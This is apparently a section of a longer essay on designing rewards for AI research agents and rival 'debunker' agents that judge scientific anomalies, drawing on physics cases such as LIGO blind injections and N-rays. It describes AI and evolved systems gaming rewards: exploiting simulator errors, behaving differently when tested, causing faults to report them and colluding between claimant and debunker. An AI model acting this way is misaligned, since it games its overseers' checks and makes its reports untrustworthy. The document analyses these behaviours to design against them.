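In the altered scenes, a discovery counted only if the agent stated the complete law and its experiments supported every claim. GPT-6 Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told Astra that laws might be different and gave it a clue, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

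Claude Opus 5 identified the law nearly as often as Astra (16.7% of runs versus 19.0%), but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. Rewarding only the right law would have given the two models almost equal scores. But the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company as Astra, and AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves, so the real difference between the two may be smaller.

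None of the three projects appears to plant faults in the instruments. Wiemann and colleagues list the lack of systematic instrument errors as a limitation of their worlds. An agent could therefore do very well in all three without learning to tell a new law from an error caused by a drifting microscope.

### Paying for claims and for reports of faults

To train that skill, a designer could use payments like these:

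| What the designer did | Agent reports that the law fails | Agent reports faulty equipment | Agent reports an unexplained discrepancy | Agent reports nothing unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a law | 100 | −100 | 20 | 0 |
| Planted a fault | −100 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Changed nothing | −100 | −100 | −40 | 0 |

The agent earns the full 100 only if it identifies the particular law or fault. If it gets the category right but the details wrong, it earns nothing. When the three kinds of run are equally common, an agent that always gives the same answer can't earn more than zero on average.

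Suppose the agent is sure that something is wrong, and thinks the probability that the law is wrong is p. Claiming a violation then earns 200p − 100 on average, provided the agent gets the details right. This is more than the 20 for reporting an unexplained discrepancy only when p is above 60%. An honest agent with a puzzling result can therefore still earn 20 by reporting it as unexplained, whereas a penalty for failed replications might have discouraged it from reporting the result at all.

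The simulated microscope should also drift when the agent skips a calibration, or the agent won't learn the consequences of neglect. But the designer must not reward the agent for reporting faults it caused. Otherwise the agent could let the microscope drift, report the drift and collect a reward of 100 every time. In a simulator, the designer can see whether the agent caused a fault, which is much harder in a real laboratory.

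The proportion of true anomalies in training also matters. Suppose changed laws and planted faults are equally common in training, and the agent sees evidence that is nine times as likely under a changed law. If it claims a violation on that evidence, it will be right 90% of the time. In a laboratory where only 8 of 108 anomalies are true, the same evidence makes a violation only 42% likely.

The designer could instead train on the realistic mix, but then blaming the equipment is right 93% of the time. Requiring the agent to name the fault prevents it from being rewarded for a vague answer. But if drift caused 40% of the faults, always blaming drift would still earn a reward of about 30 per run, so the designer should vary the faults.

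### Planted signals in real experiments

Physicists have long planted false signals in real data. LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy are observatories that work together to search for gravitational waves. A small group of members could secretly imitate a wave using devices built into the LIGO detectors. Everyone else knew this might happen, but not when or how often.

On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded a fake signal that looked like two massive objects spiralling into each other. LIGO recounts that the analysts, who did not know it was fake, calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They found no plausible instrumental cause, wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They learned the truth on 14 March 2011, when they opened an envelope that revealed it.

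The exercise tested the whole process from the first alert to the finished paper, and it showed that the teams could recognise a real wave. It didn't test whether they would reject an artifact, because the planted signal imitated a real wave in every detector. It was also only one case, and *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, from the project's public data archive GWOSC, lists just six blind injections and injection tests of this type for the whole run.

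The answer key also contained a mistake. The planted signal was meant to represent a neutron star and a black hole, but the analysts had inferred two black holes in a different part of the sky. The injection software had used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. The analysts had read the data correctly, but a reward based on the original answer key would have penalised them.

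Slides from LIGO (2017) argue that the possibility of a fake signal gave every scientist a reason to doubt their first belief, whatever it was. The same possibility can also make people slow to accept a real signal. In LIGO's *New Territory*, a member recalls hearing about the first true detection in September 2015 and immediately concluding that it was an unannounced test.

Dark-matter researchers use a related method called salting. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) defines it as adding fake signal events to the data without telling the analysts how many there are or which events are fake. Researchers can instead hide the part of the data where a signal would appear, but then they can miss detector problems there.

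The team running LUX, an underground liquid xenon detector, used around 100 fake events. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains that the team made them from calibration data it had set aside, and restricted access to the list of fakes until the analysis was complete. *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018) describes another experiment, in which researchers replaced a secret number of real events, between 280 and 840, with artificial ones. They changed only the recorded pulses and kept details such as the time stamps, so these would not reveal which events were fake.

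Salting mainly guards against analysts adjusting their selection rules to keep or remove particular events, as may have happened with the pentaquark. Analysts who don't know which events are real can't easily steer the result.

A designer could do the same with an AI agent in a real laboratory. Someone would occasionally and secretly fit a worn tip, or supply a sample known to have 20% more friction than its label suggests. The reward table would apply only to these planted cases, and any other anomaly would go to replication. As long as the agent couldn't tell which cases were planted, it would have a reason to treat every anomaly carefully. The list of planted cases would need to be kept where the agent couldn't find it, even by reading old logs.

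### Simulators have faults of their own

A simulator only approximates the laws its designer wrote down, and an agent rewarded for finding violations may find the errors in the approximation instead. Many simulators advance time in small steps. The simplest method, named after Leonhard Euler, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this adds energy every time:

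energy after a step = energy before × (1 + (ωΔt)²)

Here ω measures how fast the weight oscillates, and Δt is the length of each step. If ωΔt is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles after 70 steps. If the weight oscillates a tenth as fast, doubling takes about 7,000 steps.

Some simulated creatures evolved to exploit this error in the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that Karl Sims was breeding virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used Euler's method, and some gained free energy and unrealistic speed by twitching small body parts very quickly.

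Lehman and colleagues collected several similar cases:

- Soft robots evolved to have very few cells, because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed them back out moved them along.
- A program searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom in the same place. After physicists corrected their model, it found an arrangement that broke a different law.
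- A program for stopping aircraft on a carrier produced forces so large that the computer sometimes recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score for a gentle landing.

Newer learning methods do this too. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that learned hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine that LongChang also uses. The seekers jumped onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders pushed ramps through the wall by angling them into a corner.

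Using a neural network as the simulator doesn't solve the problem. An agent trained in a learned version of the game Doom found a way of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which would not have worked in the real game. Real equipment has loopholes as well. Bird and Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that generates a steady signal, but some circuits acted as radios and amplified signals from nearby computers.

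These systems were rewarded for speed, low energy or winning, and broke physical laws only to achieve those goals. An anomaly reward would directly reward the violation itself, and creating energy from nothing would be one of the largest anomalies available.

The payment table doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the designer changed nothing, but a numerical error makes the simulator add energy. An agent that reports the extra energy is describing its world accurately, yet it loses 100 under the table, which could teach it to ignore good evidence. If the designer instead grades claims by checking what the simulator does, the agent earns 100 for finding a numerical error.

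Even deliberate safeguards can make the correct answer unclear. In one LongChang scene, red balls attract each other with a force that, like gravity, grows as they get closer. Below a distance of 0.5, the formula makes the force shrink towards zero so that it can't become infinite. Yang and colleagues tell their judge to distinguish such safeguards from the law itself, but an agent in the room can't tell them apart.

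A designer can catch many of these errors by replicating every rewarded claim inside the simulator. If the time step is halved, Euler's method adds energy only about half as fast, whereas an intended change in a law has the same effect. DiscoverPhysics offers six methods for advancing time, so a designer could also check a claim by rerunning the simulation with another method. This takes seconds, but it misses errors that all the methods share, such as a bug in the force formula.

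### Faults nobody thought to plant

Designers can only plant faults they have thought of, and they might not have thought of OPERA's badly connected fibre. Training on planted faults helps with unforeseen ones only if the agent learns habits that work on both, such as remeasuring old delays and swapping one component at a time.

The LUX dark matter experiment provides some evidence in each direction. *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) reports that a treatment meant to make the detector's electrodes work better also left electric charge on its plastic walls. The charge bent the paths of electrons, so those that started near the edge came out about 10 cm from the centre, compared with 20 cm before the treatment. Routine calibrations with known radioactive sources revealed the change, even though nobody had planned for this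 fault.

The fake events, known as salt, were less helpful for finding detector faults. Akerib and colleagues identified two groups of faulty events only after removing the salt, and then had to add new selection rules. This isn't very surprising, because the salt imitated dark matter, not detector faults. But it shows that a team can handle planted events well and still miss real artifacts in the same data.

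In LongChang, GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in a third of its runs in one scene and two-thirds in another. Yang and colleagues then had a model design three new scenes by changing or combining the laws of those two, and Astra discovered none of the new laws. This is only a weak hint that training on known laws may not carry over to new ones, because the new scenes were meant to be harder and nobody had trained Astra on the originals. Wiemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning could raise scores on their benchmark, but warn that higher scores wouldn't show that the skill carries over to scientific discovery in general.

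Researchers don't seem to have trained an agent on planted instrument faults and then tested it on unfamiliar ones. A designer could start by leaving one category of fault out of training. The friction agent might train on drift, worn tips and bugs in the code, then be tested on samples with a film on the surface. A harder test would use faults that real laboratories discovered by accident, chosen by people who hadn't seen the list of training faults. The designer would need to disguise famous cases such as OPERA's, because a language model's training data probably includes accounts of them.

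An agent might also learn to be careful only in simulations. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test's inputs look like those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so many still passed the test.

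An agent could similarly learn to calibrate only when the data look simulated. Planting faults in the real laboratory would make this harder, because the agent could no longer assume that real data were not part of a test.

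## Can a rival agent be paid to explain anomalies away?

So far, the agent that reports an anomaly has also had to look for its own mistakes. A designer can give that job to a debunker, a second agent rewarded for finding an ordinary cause for the anomaly. This can work, but if the debunker is rewarded just for the verdict "artifact", it will give that verdict every time and investigate nothing. It is better to reward it for naming a cause that a laboratory can remove and put back.

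### Claimant, debunker and judge

Suppose the friction agent, now the claimant, reports friction 20% above the textbook value. It hands over its raw readings, code, calibration records and a list of every analysis it ran, and the debunker gets time on the microscope. When the debunker suspects a cause, it proposes a test and predicts the result. For example, it might predict that the excess will fall below 2% with a new tip and return when the old tip goes back on. A laboratory runs the test for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The judge, a person or a third agent, only has to compare the result with the prediction.

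The debunker receives its reward as soon as the laboratory confirms the cause, which could take an afternoon. The claimant then gets no reward for the anomaly and may receive a penalty. If the debunker runs out of time before the laboratory confirms a cause, the anomaly goes to independent replication, and the claimant gets its reward only if the replication succeeds.

A debunker therefore reduces the need for replication but doesn't replace it. In the running example, the original agent makes 8 true claims and 100 false ones. If the debunker finds the artifact behind 60 of the false claims, 48 claims need replication instead of 108. The debunker also has a reason to change the parts of the original experiment that replicators would copy. The chemists who made LK-99 without copper sulfide in effect did a debunker's job.

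### Debate as a model

The arrangement resembles a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements to convince a human judge. The judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

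One of their examples shows how a debate can reduce a huge question to a small one. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous x, and how many up to x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until only a single number is in dispute, which the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge who can only do quick checks could in theory settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

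A debunker could have divided OPERA's timing chain in a similar way. If one of the seven delays was wrong, the debunker would have found it in three rounds by having half of the remaining chain remeasured each time. But Bob can calculate which of Alice's counts is false, whereas a debunker doesn't know which delay is wrong until somebody measures it. OPERA also had two faults that partly cancelled each other out, which makes such a search less reliable.

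Irving and colleagues recognise a related limit. Agents can show the judge small parts of a large body of evidence, but this works only if they can't fake what they show. They can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads, for example, if the coin stays hidden. In the paper's experiment, a program's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits from six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Those pixels were always genuine. A drifting microscope gives wrong readings even if nobody fakes them, so a debunker needs to be able to take new ones.

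Results with language models are mixed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters argued about a story that only they could read, and training them to win made the judge more accurate. The paper also describes an earlier study in which debate didn't help judges, and the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a chain of reasoning so long that the honest one can't find a short rebuttal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether lying is harder than telling the truth when statements aren't easy to check. Scientific anomalies are often hard to check, and debaters arguing about them have no equivalent of the story to consult for the answer.

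### Why a debunker needs more than the data

Fa and Culjak apply a similar idea to science. They propose a falsification-first standard, under which a claim made with an agent's help isn't complete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. Refutation used to take too much time to demand of everyone, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attack one just as easily.

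Their own small experiment shows the danger of giving a debunker only the data. They asked two agents to analyse the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no link. Both had to make defensible choices, and both succeeded.

| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
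|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, but the second interval contains the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect the link, so it didn't refute it. A debunker rewarded for making effects disappear could use a similarly imprecise analysis on almost any small effect, true or false.

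Fa and Culjak also discuss POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis and combines the results while controlling the false positive rate. It validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates, in much less time. But POPPER has only worked with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak want such systems to design new experiments to distinguish rival explanations.

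### Robert Wood and the missing prism

It took an afternoon to debunk N-rays, a new form of radiation that René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced in 1903. The rays supposedly made sparks and luminous paint a little brighter, and observers judged the change by eye in a dark room. Hines says in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* that at least 30 papers claimed to confirm the rays in less than a year, although laboratories with better methods couldn't find them.

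Robert Wood, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, visited in 1904 and described several tests in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints:

- The observers said they could see a spark dim whenever a hand blocked the rays. When Wood asked them to say when his hand was in the way, their answers bore no relation to its movements.
- An aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, which an observer located with a line of luminous paint. Wood secretly removed the prism, and the bright positions stayed where they were.
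- Wood asked which way round he had placed the prism. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials, and blamed fatigue.
- A steel file supposedly made a dim clock face easier to see. It still worked after Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood.

Some of these tests are stronger than others. Someone guessing left or right would be wrong three times in a row one time in eight. The missing prism is much better evidence, because the rays couldn't form a spectrum without it. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* reports that Wood asked Blondlot to repeat the observation and that Blondlot insisted he saw the same pattern.

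Blondlot's side also had photographs, which seem more objective. But Wood estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25%, and somebody who knew which image was which moved the plate by hand every five seconds. Wood proposed a blind test with two identical-looking screens, one that blocked the rays and one that let them through, so that whoever exposed the plates wouldn't know which one was in place.

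A replication gate that accepted any repeat of the experiment would have passed the 30 confirming papers. Wood succeeded by changing the conditions without telling the observers. His tests also illustrate two ways to refute an anomaly. He removed the prism, the supposed cause, and the effect remained. The effect vanished when he hid his hand movements, which ruled out the observers' expectations as an ordinary cause. A debunker should be able to earn its reward either way.

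### An antenna that was too warm

Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson tried to debunk their own anomaly and could not. In 1963 they began preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Bell Labs in New Jersey for radio astronomy. Radio astronomers express noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. According to Wilson's *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation* (1978), the antenna should have measured 3.3 kelvin, with 2.3 from the atmosphere and 1 from the ground and the antenna's walls combined, but it measured about 7.5.

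They could trust this figure because they had built a switch that compared the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. They then spent months looking for an ordinary cause. The tests in this table come from Wilson, except the last, which Caltech (1979) describes.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere gives off more than they thought | Tilt the antenna, so that it looks through more air | The noise rose just as it should for 2.2–2.4 kelvin overhead |
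| Man-made radio noise | Point the antenna at New York City | Nothing significantly above the Earth's own temperature |
| The Milky Way | Look away from it, and extrapolate from lower frequencies | About 0.02 kelvin expected, and changes only near the Milky Way |
| The antenna itself | Evict two nesting pigeons and tape over the rivets and joints | The noise fell by perhaps half a degree |

Penzias compared the remaining noise to "cigar smoke in a room where there is no cigar." He then heard by chance about a group at Princeton that expected the Big Bang to have left microwave radiation behind. The Princeton group was already building an apparatus to look for it, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' research profile of Wilson. The two groups published companion papers in 1965, and the radiation became some of the best evidence for the Big Bang.

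Other engineers at Bell Labs had already measured the excess. A receiver built in 1959 was about 3 kelvin noisier than it should have been, and a later one on the same horn antenna was 3.3 kelvin too noisy. Both differences were smaller than the experimental errors, so they attracted little attention. That was reasonable at the time, but it shows how easily people can explain away a real anomaly without testing the explanation.

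### What should the debunker be paid for?

If 99 of every 100 claims are artifacts, a debunker that always answers "artifact" is right 99% of the time. But it gives the same answer for every claim, so the designer learns nothing about which one deserves replication.

Suppose the debunker can investigate a claim at a cost of 20. Investigation finds and confirms the cause of 60% of artifacts, and never finds a false cause for a true anomaly. The table compares four ways to reward the debunker. The last column shows the average outcome when a claim is true.

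| What earns the reward | Always answers "artifact" | Investigates every claim | Investigates a true anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct verdict (100, or −100 if wrong) | 98 | 78 | −120 |
| A named cause that the laboratory confirms (100) | 0 | 39 | −20 |
| An accurate probability | −0.01 | −20 | −17 |
| Resolving the anomaly either way (100) | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Under the first rule, investigating is a waste of money. Even when the debunker finds no cause, the chance that the anomaly is true rises only from 1% to 2.5%, so its best answer is still "artifact".

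The second rule solves this, because a verdict alone earns nothing. But the debunker always loses money on true anomalies, so if it can choose which claims to investigate, it will avoid the ones that look real, which are the ones that most need a thorough check.

The third rule uses a proper scoring rule, the general name for rules that, like the quadratic one suggested earlier for claimants, reward honest probabilities the most. Let p be the debunker's stated probability that the anomaly is true, and let x be 1 if it turns out to be true and 0 if it is an artifact. A quadratic version is

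payment = 100 × [(0.01 − x)² − (p − x)²]

A debunker that always states the base rate of 1% earns nothing. One that always states 0% gains 0.01 for each artifact but loses about 2 for each true anomaly, so it loses slightly on average. These payments remove the incentive to call everything an artifact, but they give the debunker little reason to investigate. An investigation usually changes the probability from 1% to either 0% or 2.5%, which improves the average score by only 0.015. The designer would have to multiply the payments by more than 1,300 to cover the investigation's cost of 20.

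A logarithmic rule works better when true anomalies are rare. It pays ln(p / 0.01) for a true anomaly and ln[(1 − p) / 0.99] for an artifact. The same investigation then earns 16% of what perfect knowledge would earn, compared with 1.5% under the quadratic rule. But a debunker that assigns 0% to a true anomaly gets an infinite penalty, so the designer has to set a minimum probability.

Planted anomalies help more. If half of the claims in training are true, an investigation improves the quadratic score by 10.7, more than 700 times as much as before, and doubling the payments covers its cost. The debunker will then expect far too many true anomalies in the real laboratory, but the designer can correct for this. In the balanced mix, an unexplained claim has a 71% chance of being true, or odds of 2.5 to 1. Dividing those odds by 99 gives the chance in the real laboratory, 2.5%.

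The fourth rule pays the debunker 100 for any resolution, whether it confirms an ordinary cause or the anomaly survives its tests and then passes independent replication, which the table assumes happens for 80% of true anomalies and no artifacts. This is the only rule that would have rewarded most of what Penzias and Wilson did. Under the second rule, they could have claimed a reward only for the pigeons and the tape, which explained roughly an eighth of the excess.

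The weakness of this scheme is that some artifacts pass replication. If 14.5% pass, as in an earlier example, a debunker could earn about 15 per claim by calling every anomaly a survivor without testing any. The designer should therefore pay for a survivor only after the debunker has completed a required set of tests. If those tests cost 20 per claim, a debunker who calls every anomaly a survivor would lose money.

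### Making the two agents bet

A designer can also score the claimant and the debunker against each other. Let c be the claimant's stated probability that the anomaly is true and d the debunker's. The debunker pays the claimant

100 × [(d − x)² − (c − x)²]

and a negative amount means that the claimant pays the debunker. Suppose the claimant states 60% and the debunker 5%. If the anomaly is true, the claimant receives about 74. If it is an artifact, the claimant pays about 36. When the real chance is 10%, the claimant loses 25 on average. It would have done better to state 10%, which would have earned it a quarter of a point. Whatever one agent states, the other does best on average by stating its honest belief.

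The bet can be settled only if someone finds out whether the anomaly is true. The designer of a planted case knows at once, but any other case has to wait for replication, which takes time and can share the original work's errors. The claimant also profits if the debunker is badly informed, so it has a reason to hide the fact that a calibration record is missing. It should therefore have to hand over its files before either agent states a probability.

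### Collusion and untestable causes

Under the bet, the two agents can't gain by working together, because whatever one gains, the other loses. The other rules lack this protection. Suppose the designer rewards the debunker 100 for a confirmed cause and penalizes the claimant 20. The claimant can loosen a tip on purpose, the debunker can "discover" it, and together they gain 80. If one model plays both roles and training sums their rewards, the model could learn to do this without any explicit agreement. Rewarding survivors creates a similar problem, because both agents then receive 100 for an artifact that passes replication.

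The designer can reward each role separately, choose the debunker at random and leave replication to a laboratory paid a flat fee. Paying the debunker's reward from the claimant's fine would also remove their joint profit. But a fine of 20 would barely cover the cost of an investigation, and a much larger one would discourage honest claimants from reporting uncertain results.

Some proposed causes, such as "contamination" or "an unknown systematic error", are too vague to test because they could explain almost any result. Claimants can be vague too, as when Blondlot's side blamed fatigue or told Wood that his eyes weren't sensitive enough. A debunker should have to state what to change, how far the effect will shrink and in which conditions. If the change removes only part of the effect, as the tape did for the antenna, the debunker should earn only the same share of the reward.

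The test must also leave the instrument able to detect a real effect. A debunker could make the friction excess disappear by adding so much vibration that the microscope can't measure anything. To detect this, the laboratory can measure, under the same conditions, a reference sample that has 20% extra friction. If the extra friction in the reference sample disappears too, the test doesn't count.

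### Can current agents find the faults?

A good payment rule won't help much if the debunker can't recognise a false result. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which an agent proposes a question, designs a study, reads a result and decides whether to repeat the study, move on or draw a conclusion. The game sometimes returns a plausible but false result, and the agent scores a hit if it immediately asks to repeat the study.

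Cui also showed the false results to the models outside the game and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Inside the game, they could do even worse. Cui thinks this is because keeping track of a long investigation leaves less attention for doubting the latest result.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because answering a yes-or-no question is different from choosing to repeat a study instead of moving on. The agents also rarely repeated a study after a true result, so a request to repeat was a useful warning, but they didn't ask often enough. They saw only written summaries, and a well-made false result may have contained nothing they could detect. The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Cui suggests having separate agents propose and verify, but didn't test this.

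It might take more than a new prompt to turn a research agent into a debunker. Of the runs that Ríos-García and colleagues analysed, 53% included a hypothesis that the agent never designed a test for, and only 7% included several independent tests of one hypothesis. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But both scaffolds were general-purpose, and neither told the agent to look for faults.

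Zhang and Li found that agents often notice a problem but don't act on it. When the researchers removed the evidence for the official answer, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question. In 84% of those runs, they gave the official answer anyway, partly because the format forced them to choose. When the data were reversed, the agents claimed full support for their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed the data, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer. An agent's stated confidence can therefore reveal doubts that don't show in its verdict, so there is good reason to ask a debunker for a probability.

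AI critics also find faults that aren't there. Luo and colleagues' auditor flagged 30% of the sound projects even when it had the logs and code. Its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 78% of the faulty ones. Suppose a debunker did equally well on 100 claims, one of which is true. It would flag about 77 of the 99 artifacts, which would save a lot of laboratory time, but it would have a 30% chance of flagging the only discovery. About 3% of the claims it didn't flag would be true.

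The case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, because the main agents caught all five of their helpers' known false reports.

### How a debunker dismisses a true anomaly

A debunker that has seen thousands of artifacts and hardly any discoveries will expect the next anomaly to be an artifact too. That expectation is usually right, but it can lead the debunker to dismiss a true anomaly. Knowledge learned from textbooks can have the same effect. Zhang and Li's reversed data roughly imitated a true anomaly by contradicting established biology, and the Claude agents kept the textbook answer in 30% of runs.

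An AI judge can make this worse. Zhang and Li gave language-model judges the original answer key and asked them to grade pairs of runs on the reversed data. A run that followed the data beat one that ignored them only about 12% of the time. When they told the judges to grade on whether the answer followed from the evidence, the figure rose to more than 70%. If the claimant, debunker and judge all use the same model, they may also miss the same errors.

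Hiding names made Zhang and Li's agents much more likely to follow the data, and a designer could do the same by labelling the friction sample "material 7". But then the debunker would have no way to tell that the material tends to pick up a film of oil in humid air. One solution is to have one debunker suggest causes with the name visible and another interpret the test results with the name hidden.

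A persistent debunker can also dismiss a true anomaly by luck. Suppose it tests 20 possible causes, and each test has a 2% chance of making a real effect seem to disappear. The chance that a true anomaly survives all 20 is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

so the debunker would explain away a third of all discoveries. This is the same problem as trying 40 analyses and reporting the best one. The solution is to require the debunker to put the cause back and show that the effect returns. If the second test is also wrong 2% of the time, and independently of the first, a true anomaly survives all 20 causes 99% of the time.

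The designer can measure how often this happens by secretly giving the debunker true anomalies, such as the mislabelled samples described earlier. If the debunker finds an "ordinary cause" for 30 out of 100 of them, it is probably explaining away real discoveries too. Checking a random sample of the claims it has dismissed would be a more direct test, but so few of those are true anomalies that a laboratory might have to replicate hundreds to find one.
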